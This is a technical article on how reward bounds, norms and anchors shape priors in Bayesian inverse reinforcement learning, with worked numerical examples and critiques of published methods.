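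The proposed alternative bounds V*(s) and the advantages Q*(s,a) − V*(s) instead of the rewards. A Boltzmann-rational expert's policy determines the advantages, so every class whose advantages fall within the bound has the same cube of possible V* values, and all the slices have equal volume. The induced prior on classes can still be uneven because it also includes a Jacobian, det(I − γP), where P contains the transition probabilities under the best actions.

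In the example with two states and γ = 0.9, this determinant is 0.1 if moving is best and 0.01 if staying is best. A uniform prior on Lazzati and Metelli's set therefore gives ten-to-one odds that moving is better, compared with just under two to one for the box. They correct for the determinant when the expert is perfectly optimal, but not when the expert is Boltzmann-rational. The missing correction does not harm their method, which estimates the policy first and then averages over that policy's slice. It would matter to an analyst who had few demonstrations and used the set as a prior.

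### The missing denominator

The posterior that Ramachandran and Amir print does not explicitly include the sum over actions in the denominator of the expert model:

p(R | D) = exp(α Σᵢ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) p(R) / Z'

They call Z' a normalising constant and say that a sampler does not need it, because the sampler uses only ratios of densities. This is correct for p(D), the overall probability of the demonstrations, which is the same for every reward. But Z' also includes the sum Σ_b exp(αQ*(sᵢ,b)) for each observed step, and these sums depend on R.

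Adding c to every reward raises every Q* by c/(1 − γ) and so multiplies the printed expression for k observed steps by exp(αkc/(1 − γ)). For k = 10, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is e¹⁰⁰ᶜ. With these values and a box prior, nearly all of the probability within a class lies near the upper bound. Unless the class barely fits in the box, its highest reward is within 0.05 of Rmax with probability above 99%.

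The error also changes the relative probabilities of the classes. If every reward equals Rmax, every action has the largest value the box allows, so no other reward function can have a higher density, whatever the expert did. Yet under this constant reward, the expert would choose actions at random.

Suppose the expert in the two rooms goes to room 2 on seven steps out of ten and finishes in the room where it started. With α = 1, γ = 0.9 and both rewards uniform on [−1, 1], the two formulas give these results:

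| Steps observed | Formula | Posterior mean of d | Probability that room 2 is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With the denominator | 0.57 | 84% |
| 10 | Without it | 0.10 | 70% |
| 1,000, same proportions | With the denominator | 0.94 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000, same proportions | Without it | 0.001 | 70% |

Without the denominator, more data bring the estimated gap closer to zero, and the analyst never becomes more confident about which room is better.

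*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which infers a designer's true goal from the reward function the designer wrote, describes the denominator's role as calibration. Rating all behaviour higher does not make a reward function more likely, because the denominator rises too. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that a robot can safely ignore the denominator if it is the same for every candidate reward. In their model, a person chooses among whole trajectories. They find that when the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weight vector has unit length, the denominator is constant only if the possible feature totals form a sphere centred on zero, which they consider hard to arrange in practice.

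Hoegerman and Losey also compared methods on three simulated robot tasks: pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee. In each task, 100 simulated people gave three demonstrations each. Ignoring the denominator produced the least accurate reward estimates in all three tasks. Their method avoids calculating the denominator by sampling an extra trajectory that makes it cancel. When there are few actions, the extra trajectory is unnecessary because the denominator is a simple sum once Q* is known.

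*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is one of the later papers that restore the denominator, and it uses a uniform prior. But *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) repeats the version with a constant Z in its summary of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, although its own method trains a neural network and does not sample from that posterior. The fault is in the formula, since Ramachandran and Amir's sampling algorithm accepts any density and would work equally well with the correct one.

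### The Gaussian as a soft bound

Independent Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation σ replace the walls of the box with a penalty that grows with the square of each reward. This makes shifts easy to handle. If m is the average of the N rewards, then

Σ Rᵢ² = N m² + Σ (Rᵢ − m)²

so the prior density is a product of one factor for the overall level and another for the differences. Integrating over all shifts removes the first factor. Restricting the same density to rewards that sum to zero sets m = 0 and turns the first factor into 1. Both methods leave the same prior on differences, in which the gap between any two rewards has variance 2σ².

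Under the box prior, integrating over shifts and requiring rewards to sum to zero give different priors on the reward gap. For two options with rewards between −1 and 1, integrating over shifts gives a triangular prior, while the zero-sum constraint gives a uniform prior on [−2, 2]. The results also differ under a Gaussian prior if the variances are unequal. With independent rewards of variance 1 and 4, the gap has variance 5 after integrating over shifts and 3.2 after imposing a zero sum.

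A Laplacian prior penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, so within each class its density is highest when the median reward is zero. This suits tasks where most states have negligible rewards.

Unlike the box, a Gaussian excludes no class, so enough data can overcome it. Suppose the expert in the two rooms goes to room 2 on 950 steps out of 1,000, and σ = 0.58, the standard deviation of a uniform reward on [−1, 1]. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the posterior for d peaks at about 3.15 and predicts that the expert goes to room 2 about 94% of the time. Under the box, d cannot exceed 2 and the prediction cannot exceed 86%.

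The 3×3 grid of Bajgar and colleagues shows the same difference. They use independent Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 10, so the reward of −30 on one tile is three standard deviations from the mean, which is unlikely but possible. A uniform prior with the same standard deviation would run from −17.3 to 17.3 and exclude the true reward.

A Gaussian prior still makes a strong assumption about the scale of the rewards when a task has many states. With 100 states, the standard deviation of the rewards across states is typically within about 7% of σ. As with Rmax, only the product βσ affects the predicted behaviour, so choosing σ amounts to choosing how decisive the expert is likely to be.

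If the expert is perfectly optimal, the demonstrations cannot correct this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) starts with a Gaussian prior and excludes reward vectors that would make any observed action suboptimal. Multiplying a reward vector by a positive number doesn't change whether it is excluded. If the Gaussian is also centred on zero with equal variances, a vector's length is independent of its direction. The demonstrations then change the probabilities of different directions but leave the distribution of lengths as the analyst set it.

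## Unit-norm weight vectors

A task with thousands of states has too many rewards to infer one by one. Analysts therefore often build the reward from a short list of features, which are measurements of the state such as a car's speed or its distance from the lane centre:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The vector φ(s) lists the k features of state s, and the weights w determine how much each feature adds to the reward. The total reward of a trajectory τ is w·Φ_τ, where Φ_τ is the sum of φ(s) over its states. Many analysts also fix the length of w at 1, usually measured by the L2 norm, √(w₁² + … + wₖ²), and sometimes by the L1 norm, |w₁| + … + |wₖ|.

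Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, give a reason for this. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, infers the weights from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The model has the same form as the choice between A and B above:

P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βw·(Φ₂ − Φ₁)))

The method samples weight vectors of L2 length 1 from the posterior and calculates each policy's expected total reward under every sample. Doubling a weight vector would double these totals, so without a common length the longest vectors would dominate the average. In the Atari game Beam Rider, the method predicted mean totals of 17, 23, 46 and 58 for four partly trained policies, which matches the order of their true average scores (481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587).

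*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier version of the method, fixes the L1 norm instead. It notes that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies. But the choice of norm can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two directions: all weight on feature 1, or equal weight on features 1 and 2. Policy A collects 2 more units of feature 1 than policy B and 5 fewer units of feature 2. Under the L2 norm, A's advantage is 2 in the first case and −2.12 in the second, so B has the higher average. Under the L1 norm, the advantages are 2 and −1.5, so A has the higher average.

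### What a fixed length says about the expert

The weights and β enter the likelihood only through the product βw. If the analyst sets the length of w to 1 and also chooses β, then βw has length β, and the demonstrations can change only its direction. The log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another then cannot exceed β times the length of Φ₂ − Φ₁. The constraint therefore fixes how noisy the expert is assumed to be, as well as the units of the reward.

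Brown and colleagues use β = 1 in their Atari experiments. With β fixed, the likelihood depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling them turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. Adding the same constant to both trajectories' totals leaves the likelihood unchanged. Brown and colleagues nonetheless describe the likelihood as invariant to affine transformations of the rewards, which include changes of scale as well as shifts.

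They use this invariance to justify also requiring the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a non-negative total reward, w·Φ₁ ≥ 0, where Φ₁ is that demonstration's feature vector. In their view, this only shifts the range of totals. But a linear reward cannot shift freely unless one of its features is constant, and even then the total shifts more for longer trajectories. The requirement removes exactly half of the sphere of possible weight vectors.

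How noisy the expert must be also depends on trajectory length. Suppose two trajectories differ by 0.02 per step in the only feature that matters, with β = 1 and a weight of 1. Over 50 steps, their totals differ by 1, so the model predicts that the expert picks the better trajectory 73% of the time. Over 500 steps, they differ by 10, and the predicted probability is more than 99.99%.

The units of the features have the same effect. If a driver cares only about distance and one route is 2 km shorter, the model predicts that the driver takes the shorter route 88% of the time. If the analyst records distance in metres and keeps β and the unit norm, the predicted odds of that choice become e²⁰⁰⁰ to one.

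A value of β therefore has no meaning on its own. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) teach a simulated robot which terrain to drive on. They describe β = 1 as optimal behaviour and β = 0 as random, and choose 0.3 to express fairly low confidence in the demonstrator. Yet their posterior puts almost all its probability on a single weight for asphalt, with an entropy of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, where 1 means complete uncertainty. Over 100 steps, a weight difference of 1 adds 30 to the exponent even at β = 0.3. The likelihood they print also lacks its denominator. This omission favours high weights, and the estimated weight for asphalt is the highest they allow.

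### The wrong length also changes the direction

If both the length and β are wrong, the direction will be wrong too, which matters even to an analyst who cares only about the relative importance of features. Suppose an expert makes equal numbers of two kinds of choice, one where the options differ by one unit of feature 1 and one where they differ by one unit of feature 2. The true βw is (2, 1), so the expert picks the option with more of the feature 88% of the time in the first kind of choice and 73% of the time in the second. Feature 1 is twice as important as feature 2, and the length of βw is √5, or about 2.24.

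With unlimited data, the posterior settles on the direction that fits best at the assumed length:

| Assumed length of βw | Estimated w₁/w₂ | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (too short by a factor of √5) | 1.7 | 4° |
| 2.24 (correct) | 2 | 0° |
| 5 (too long by a factor of √5) | 4.3 | 13° |

If the assumed length is too short, the model cannot match both frequencies, and the best fit makes the weights more equal. If the assumed length is too long, a large weight on feature 2 would predict far fewer mistakes than the expert makes, so the estimate moves towards feature 1.

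The error is larger when the analyst overstates the expert's rationality. Bajgar and colleagues found the same asymmetry in grid-world experiments with a method that does not impose a unit norm. They simulated experts at four values of β, from random to optimal, and ran the inference on each expert with all four values. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared safer than overestimating it.

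### Which directions each norm favours

How a prior on normalised weights distributes probability over directions depends on the norm, though analysts often call such a prior "uniform". Suppose the weights are uniform inside the L1 ball, the region where |w₁| + … + |wₖ| ≤ 1. With two features, the region is a diamond that reaches a distance of 1 from the centre along each axis but only 0.71 along the diagonals.

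To find the density of a direction, take a unit vector u and a narrow cone around it. If the region extends a distance r along u, the part of the cone inside it has a volume proportional to rᵏ. For the L1 ball, r = 1/(|u₁| + … + |uₖ|), so

density of u ∝ 1 / (|u₁| + … + |uₖ|)ᵏ

If u puts all its weight on one feature, the sum is 1. If it weights all features equally, each entry has size 1/√k and the sum is √k. Single-feature directions therefore have (√k)ᵏ = k^(k/2) times the density of equal-weight ones. The ratio is 2 for two features, 16 for four and 100,000 for ten.

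The same ratios hold for a uniform prior on the surface of the ball, where the L1 norm is exactly 1. All the flat faces are equally far from the centre, so a cone's volume is proportional to the area where it meets the surface. For the 65 features that Brown and Niekum use with a uniform prior, the ratio is about 10⁵⁹. Brown and colleagues draw the true rewards for their grid-world simulations uniformly from the L1 ball with four features, so the simulated experts' rewards also favour single-feature directions by 16 to 1.

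Drawing each weight independently and uniformly from [−1, 1] and then dividing by the L2 norm gives a prior that favors directions with weights of equal magnitude over single-feature directions. The draws fill a cube that extends a distance of 1 from the origin along each axis and √k towards each corner, where k is the number of features. The density in a direction is proportional to the kth power of this distance, so it is k^(k/2) times higher towards a corner than along an axis. Normalizing independent normal draws with mean zero and equal variances gives a uniform prior on the sphere, because their joint density depends only on the length of w.

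Changing the norm while keeping β fixed changes how noisy the expert is assumed to be. With 65 features, a weight vector drawn uniformly from the unit L1 sphere typically has an L2 norm of only about 0.17, so switching to an L2 norm of 1 at the same β makes the assumed expert nearly six times as decisive. Brown and colleagues also changed the features when they moved from L1 to L2, so the difference in Atari scores between the two papers does not isolate the effect of the norm.

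### Does the L1 norm make weights sparse?

A weight vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Statisticians associate the L1 norm with sparsity because the best-fitting point on an L1 ball often lies on a corner or edge, where some weights are exactly zero. The density ratios above do not show that a uniform prior on the ball has a similar effect, because they compare narrow cones of equal width, and very few directions lie close to an axis when there are many features.

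The table shows how often one feature out of ten has more than half of the total absolute weight:

| Uniform prior on | Density of single-feature directions relative to equal-weight ones | Probability that one feature has over half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 100,000 | 2% |
| L2 sphere | 1 | 0.05% |
| Cube | 1/100,000 | 0.0003% |

A dominant feature is about 40 times as probable under the L1 ball as under the sphere, but still unlikely. With k features, its probability under the L1 ball is k/2ᵏ⁻¹, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 65 features. Under all three priors, the probability that any weight is exactly zero is zero. An analyst who believes that only a few features matter needs a prior that encodes this belief directly, such as one that gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero.

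The prior density ratios matter more once there are data. If the demonstrations fit a single-feature direction and an equal-weight direction equally well, and leave a similarly narrow cone of plausible directions around each, the posterior odds between the two cones roughly equal the ratio of their prior densities. With ten features, switching between the L1 ball and the cube can change these odds by a factor of 10¹⁰.

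### The sphere depends on the units of the features

A uniform prior on the L2 unit sphere gives all directions equal density, but only for a given choice of feature units. Suppose a route has two features, distance in kilometres and time in hours. A uniform prior on the circle then gives a 50% probability that a kilometre matters more than an hour. If the analyst records distance in metres and again uses a uniform prior, that probability rises to 99.9%, because a metre is now as likely as an hour to matter more, and a kilometre is a thousand metres.

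In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) reduce this problem in a driving task by scaling their hand-written features so that the average over a trajectory is at most 1 in magnitude. They also bound a feature learned by a neural network to a similar range. This prevents extreme differences in units, but a feature can have a large average and still hardly differ between the available trajectories. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation across those trajectories would make the prior better reflect how much each feature affects choices, but the prior would then depend on which trajectories the analyst included.

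Overlapping features have a similar effect. If two of three features are identical, their weights add, and a uniform prior on the sphere gives a 61% probability that the duplicated feature matters more than the third. The effect is hard to judge for the 64 features in Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, because they come from a neural network and have no natural units.

### Simplex weights

A simplex constraint requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so they can serve as shares of importance. The simplex is one face of the L1 surface, and a uniform prior on it has the same density ratios as a uniform prior on the whole surface. But the constraint also fixes the sign of every weight. With ten features, it allows only one of the 1,024 possible sign combinations.

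Katz and colleagues make the same assumption about signs, without requiring the weights to add up to 1. To narrow the search, they write each feature so that people should prefer higher values, and allow only non-negative weights. This is plausible for avoiding collisions, but it depends on every formula being correct. As printed, their lane-keeping feature increases as the car moves away from the lane centre. This is probably a misprint, but a non-negative weight on such a feature could only reward moving away from the centre or have no effect, whatever drivers preferred. The sign restriction doesn't limit the feature learned by the network, because the network can reverse the sign of its output.

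Ellis and colleagues use the simplex without assuming the signs of the weights. Each of three terrains (grass, mud and asphalt) has a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. They convert the weights to positive shares with a softmax, which divides each exp(wᵢ) by the sum of all three. They then put a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for shares, on the result. Adding the same number to all three weights leaves the shares unchanged, so this prior density depends only on differences between weights. The grid still favours small differences, as the box does.

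The choice of prior affected the robot's behavior. The demonstrations contained no mud, so they gave little information about the weight on mud. The estimate was −0.69 with a nearly uniform prior on the grid and −1.25 with the Dirichlet prior. In one of three test scenarios, the robot spent 21% of its time in mud with the first estimate and 6% with the second. In the other two, it avoided mud completely with both. The analysts chose this influence openly, because they meant the Dirichlet prior to encode a preference between terrains.

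### Fixing one coefficient instead

Economists often fix the scale by setting the size of one weight to 1, so the others become ratios to it. Gao compares this rule with the unit sphere in a model of yes-or-no choices where the data do not determine the scale. Unlike the sphere, which includes every direction, the ratio rule leaves out those where the chosen weight is zero.

The ratio rule also inflates distances near these excluded directions. The ratios of the weight vectors (1, 100) and (1, 200) differ by 100, but the angle between the vectors is only 0.3°. If both ratios grow without limit while one stays twice the other, the vectors move further apart under the ratio rule, yet their directions converge. The vectors (1, 100) and (−1, 100) also have almost the same direction, but the ratio rule places them in two separate sets. Gao concludes that two sequences of estimates can converge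 under one normalisation but not the other.

The same distortion affects uncertainty estimates. With two features, an interval of width 1 for the ratio w₂/w₁ covers 53° of weight-vector directions if centred on 0, but less than 0.01° if centred on 100.

Statistical theory often requires a bounded parameter set, so analysts may restrict the ratios to between −M and M. Gao calls this a substantive restriction presented as a technical condition. With two features and M = 10, it excludes about 6% of all directions. A flat prior on the permitted ratios also favors some of the remaining directions over others. By the cone argument above, the density of u is proportional to 1/|u₁|ᵏ. In the same example, directions at the edge of the permitted range have 101 times the density of those where w₂ = 0.

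Ratios of coefficients are still useful. Gao shows that they are the same under either rule, and in travel research the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight gives the value of time in money. An analyst can put the prior on the sphere and report the ratio afterwards.

### Estimating β or the length

An analyst can respond to these objections by keeping the unit norm and inferring β from the data. The norm then only sets units, because β can give βw any length. In the example above, the analyst would recover a length of 2.24 and the correct ratio of 2.

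In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) apply the unit-norm constraint to two-player zero-sum games. They write the players' noise as a temperature, 1/β. Their method estimates the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares, then separates the two by setting the length of the weight vector to 1. They prove that, given the norm, observed play determines both weights and temperature exactly when the features provide enough independent equations and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

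Virk and colleagues also consider the case where the true length isn't 1. In theory, assuming the wrong length changes only the estimated temperature. In simulated games with 20 actions per player and eight features, they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true length, and the error in direction stayed low throughout. By contrast, the 4° and 13° errors above arose because β could not adjust.

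Bajgar and colleagues write that most Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning still require the analyst to choose β, and they leave inferring it to future work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, rather than using a single β, to represent how much attention the demonstrator pays to that feature. Each coefficient appears only in a product with its feature's weight, so every feature has an undetermined scale, and a unit norm cannot fix them all. The analyst needs other information, such as which features the demonstrator was asked to attend to.

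Inferring β does not remove the need for a prior on the length. A unit vector w and a coefficient β are simply the direction and length of the vector v = βw, so a prior on β is a prior on the length of v. If w is uniform on the sphere, the density of v is

p(v) ∝ p(β) / βᵏ⁻¹, with β = ‖v‖

A flat prior on β is therefore far from flat on v, and with many features the density on v rises steeply as v approaches zero. A flat prior on β can also make the posterior improper. With β fixed, a unit norm guarantees a proper posterior, because the sphere has finite area and the likelihood is at most 1. If β can grow without limit, the integral can diverge as it does under a flat prior on rewards, so the prior on β has to be proper.

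The alternative is to drop the unit norm and give w a prior that includes its length. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which allows for several experts with different goals, draws each weight from an independent standard normal distribution. This prior allows any length, but with many features it nearly fixes the length. The length has a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for ten features, and a mean of 8.0 with the same standard deviation for 64. An analyst who is unsure how noisy the expert is can put a broad prior on the normal distribution's standard deviation, so that the range of plausible lengths no longer narrows relative to the mean as features are added.

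## Fixed terminal, baseline and reference-action rewards

An anchor fixes one number, or one number per state, and leaves the rest free, whereas bounds and norms restrict all the rewards together. Analysts may set the value of a terminal state, where the episode ends, to zero, or fix the reward of a single state or outcome, such as declining an offer. Or they may choose a reference action, often "do nothing", and give it a reward of zero in every state.

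In the choice between A and B, fixing one option's reward excluded no equivalence class but narrowed the prior on the reward gap. With more options, fixing one reward also affects which option is likely to be best.

### The anchored option is rarely best

Suppose one of n options has a reward of zero and the other n − 1 have independent continuous priors that are symmetric about zero. The anchored option is best only if all the others are negative, so

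P(anchored option is best) = 2^−(n−1)

With three options, the prior probability that the anchored option is best is 1/4, although an analyst with no preference between them would say 1/3. With ten options, it is 1/512 instead of 1/10. The anchored option is equally unlikely to be worst, so under this prior it almost certainly ranks somewhere between the best and the worst.

Moving the anchor does not solve the problem. With ten options, the anchored one has a 1 in 10 chance of being best if each of the others has a 77% chance of falling below it, but its chance of being worst is then about 1 in 660,000.

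One can anchor an option without favoring any option by giving all n options, including that one, the same independent prior and then subtracting the anchored option's reward from the others. The n − 1 differences share the subtracted reward, so any two have a correlation of 1/2, and every option is best with probability 1/n.

The asymmetry shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Suppose an expert with β = 1 chooses each of ten options ten times, so the data favor none of them. If one reward is anchored at zero and the other nine have independent standard normal priors, a normal approximation to the posterior gives the anchored option about a 5% chance of being best, compared with 10% under the symmetric prior.

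Marketing researchers have met a similar problem in the multinomial probit model, which gives each product a utility with normally distributed noise and assumes the shopper buys the product with the highest utility. Analysts usually subtract the utility of one product, the base category, from all the others. In *A symmetric prior for multinomial probit models*, Burgette, Puelz and Hahn (2019) fitted the model to 507 households' margarine purchases, using each of six products in turn as the base. For a store brand priced at $0.20, the lowest and highest estimates of the purchase probability differed by 19%. In a larger set of 2,657 detergent purchases, the choice of base made a meaningful difference only at prices outside the observed range.

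Burgette and colleagues trace most of this sensitivity to the prior on the noise covariances, which the Boltzmann model does not have, so their figures do not measure the effect of the formula above. But the analyst makes the same underlying mistake in both cases by putting a convenient prior on differences from one option instead of on all the options. Their alternative makes the utilities sum to zero and treats every product alike. It predicted purchases better than the median base-category model in 41 of 50 simulated datasets. *Scalable Bayesian estimation in the multinomial probit model* (2020) keeps the base category but uses a prior with equal correlations, and two different bases then give almost identical predictions.

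### Ending an episode

A terminal state is an option with a fixed value, and the alternative is to go on collecting rewards. Suppose an agent can end the episode at any step, for a value of zero, or travel to any of ten states and stay there. Staying forever in a state with reward r is worth r/(1 − γ), which outweighs any rewards collected on the way if γ is near 1. Ending is therefore best only if all ten rewards are negative. If the rewards have independent priors symmetric about zero, the probability of this is 2^−10, or about 0.001.

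An analyst with this prior starts out nearly certain that the expert should keep going. If a nearly optimal expert then ends the episode, the analyst must conclude that all ten states have negative rewards, including states the expert never visited.

The centre of the prior also matters here, whereas in a task that never ends, shifting the prior mean of every reward by the same amount does not change predicted behaviour. Moving the centre of the ten rewards' normal priors from zero to one standard deviation below zero raises the probability that ending is best from 0.001 to 0.18. That probability is 0 under a uniform prior on [0, 1] and 1 under a uniform prior on [−1, 0].

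Giving the terminal state its own uncertain reward hardly helps, because the agent collects that reward only once. At γ = 0.99, a terminal reward of 1 is worth the same as staying forever in a state that gives a reward of 0.01 per step. The analyst needs uncertainty about the per-step baseline, the reward level at which continuing is as good as ending. One way to add this uncertainty is to draw an eleventh reward from the same prior and subtract it from the other ten. Ending is then best with probability 1/11.

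### How a shift becomes visible

Adding c to the reward of every step raises the value of an episode of T steps by

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or by cT without discounting. The addition cancels between two courses of action only if they last equally long. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an episode of 10 steps gains 0.96 and one of 100 steps gains 6.34. If β = 1, the expert's odds of choosing the longer episode rise by a factor of about 220.

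The shift would still be undetectable if the terminal state's value also rose by c/(1 − γ), since every episode would then gain c/(1 − γ). Fixing that value at zero rules this out. The analyst can therefore learn about the level of the rewards as well as their differences from the demonstrations, but only the level relative to the assumed value of ending.

In discounted tasks that never end, any constant cost fits an expert who behaves optimally. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, study this setting and exclude constant costs as trivial by fixing the integral of the actions' shortfalls from the optimum at 1. But if a task can end with value zero, a constant reward can explain behaviour, because a positive one makes it optimal to continue for as long as possible and a negative one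 makes it optimal to finish at once.

### The policy that does nothing

In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues noticed that longer games tended to have higher scores, and suspected that a learned reward function might give a small reward at every step regardless of what the agent did. To test this, they evaluated a policy that never acts. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, such a policy survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

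The table compares it with policy D, the most trained of their four partly trained policies. The fifth percentile is the predicted total that a policy exceeds under 95% of posterior samples. The last column shows the mean divided by the number of steps.

| Game and policy | Steps | True score | Mean predicted total | Fifth percentile | Mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, policy D | 2,965 | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.0194 |
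| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.0010 |
| Seaquest, policy D | 2,265 | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 0.0246 |
| Seaquest, doing nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0.0247 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the higher mean only because it lasts 34 times as long as policy D. It earns about a nineteenth as much per step. Subtracting 0.0005 from the reward of every step would give policy D the higher mean.

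Brown and colleagues suggest that the fifth percentile might help detect such policies, since doing nothing is very risky by that measure. But this result also depends on the baseline. Adding 0.0156 to the reward of every step would raise the idle policy's total by about 1,560, erasing its deficit, but would raise policy D's by only about 46. Adding 0.0164 would give the idle policy a better fifth percentile than policy D. Both additions are smaller than policy D's average reward per step, which is 0.0194.

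In Seaquest, the fifth percentile does not help detect the problem. A policy that does nothing earns as much reward per step as policy D, and its episodes last 44 times as long, so it scores higher on both measures.

This problem remains after subtracting a baseline from the totals. For comparison, Brown and colleagues also trained five reward networks and measured each network's predictions relative to its average prediction for policy A, their least trained policy. This removes any constant that a network adds to every total. But a constant c added to every step does not cancel, because in Beam Rider policy D lasts 1,592 steps longer than policy A, so its total keeps an extra 1,592c.

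### Does a non-negative return only shift the totals?

The same experiments also constrain the level of the rewards by requiring, as described above, that the lowest-ranked demonstration have a non-negative total. (The printed formula instead tests whether an exponential is negative, which is impossible, but the text makes the intention clear.) Brown and colleagues introduce this prior so that a reinforcement learning agent can train well on the learned reward. They are right that it does not change the log-likelihood ratios, but no prior does, since a prior does not enter the likelihood.

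Raising the reward per step adds more to the total of a longer trajectory than to that of a shorter one. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each parcel it delivers and loses 0.1 per step. One demonstration delivers five parcels in 100 steps, for a total of −5, and another delivers five in 50 steps, for a total of 0. With β = 1, the model predicts that a person prefers the faster demonstration 99.3% of the time.

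Adding 0.05 to the reward at each step raises the slower demonstration's total to zero and the faster one's to 2.5, and the predicted preference for the faster one falls to 92.4%. The prior has halved the time penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 per step. If the person's rankings reflect a penalty of 0.1, the prior excludes the correct reward.

This example includes a feature that counts steps, but the training of the Atari features does not guarantee that some combination of them is constant. Even if one were, adding it would change the length of the weight vector. Restoring the unit norm would then rescale all the log-odds, because β stays at 1.

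The weights can still be changed in a way that raises the totals of all the demonstrations equally. With only 12 demonstrations and 64 weights, many unit-length weight vectors give the same differences between demonstrations, and hence the same likelihood, but different totals for the worst demonstration. The prior keeps only the vectors for which that total is non-negative. The share it keeps generally varies between sets of differences, so the prior changes their relative probabilities. It also changes the predictions for behaviour unlike the demonstrations, such as doing nothing, because vectors that give the same differences between demonstrations can score that behaviour differently.

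Better data can determine the baseline without such a prior. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked demonstration of 3,000 idle steps in Seaquest, the idle policy's mean predicted return fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7. Ranking a long, bad trajectory below shorter, better ones is evidence against a reward that accumulates simply because time passes.

Comparing trajectories of equal length avoids the question. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier for 938 steps and scored nothing had a predicted total of 83.0, while a person who shot some of the aliens and scored 315 in 728 steps had a predicted total of only 56.2. When Brown and colleagues counted only the first 600 steps of each game, the predicted totals became 32.4 for the person who hid and 34.6 for the person who shot, and the three highest-scoring demonstrations had the three highest predicted totals.

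### A zero reward for one action in every state

When rewards can depend on the action, an anchor must fix one number per state to remove the freedom that potential shaping leaves. Economists usually set the reward for a reference action to zero, a choice that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* traces to Rust's model of when to replace an engine.

To see what this does, let R be the true reward and write (PΦ)(s,a) for the expected value of Φ at the next state after taking action a in state s. To give the reference action a₀ a reward of zero, the analyst needs a potential for which

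R(s,a₀) + γ(PΦ)(s,a₀) − Φ(s) = 0

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes a₀, so Φ(s) is the value of doing that from state s. The anchored reward is

R̃(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(PΦ)(s,a) − Φ(s)

which is the gain from taking a once and a₀ ever after, compared with taking a₀ from the start. What looks like an immediate payoff therefore already includes future consequences under the old transition rule.

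The same paper extends the result to any constraint that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Equal weights, for example, make the rewards in each state sum to zero. This constraint treats the actions alike, but Φ is then the value of acting at random, so the anchored reward still depends on the transition rule.

A prior on the anchored rewards produces the earlier asymmetry in every state. Always taking the reference action is optimal only if no single departure from it increases the return. With N states, k actions and independent priors symmetric about zero, this has probability 2^(−N(k−1)), whatever the discount factor and transition rule. For ten states and three actions, the probability is about one in a million, roughly 18 times smaller than if all 59,049 deterministic policies were equally likely.

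### Moving the reward to new dynamics

An engineer may want to use the learned reward in a task with a different transition rule P'. Adding and subtracting γP'Φ gives

R̃ = (R + γP'Φ − Φ) − γ(P' − P)Φ

The part in brackets is the true reward with potential shaping under the new rule, so it predicts the same behaviour as R. The anchored reward therefore acts in the new task like the true reward minus γ(P' − P)Φ. This error disappears if Φ is constant, but in general it depends on the values that the old behaviour left undetermined. A change in the discount factor from γ to γ' causes a similar error of (γ' − γ)PΦ.

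This problem also arises in economic models of firms entering and leaving markets. *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) shows that standard data cannot separate an incumbent's fixed cost, a new firm's entry cost and the scrap value a closing firm recovers. Applied studies set one of the three to zero.

Take a firm that earns 1 in each period it stays open and receives a scrap value of 5 when it closes for good, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Setting the scrap value to zero makes Φ = 5 for an open firm, so the profit becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. The reduction of 0.5 is what the firm loses each period by waiting to collect its scrap value. Now suppose that a firm that stays open faces a new 20% risk in each period of a disaster that closes it and leaves nothing to sell.

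| Reward function | Reward for staying | Reward for closing | Predicted to stay, old rule | Predicted to stay, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 40% |
| Closing anchored at zero | 0.5 | 0 | 99.3% | 86% |
| Staying anchored at zero | 0 | −5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

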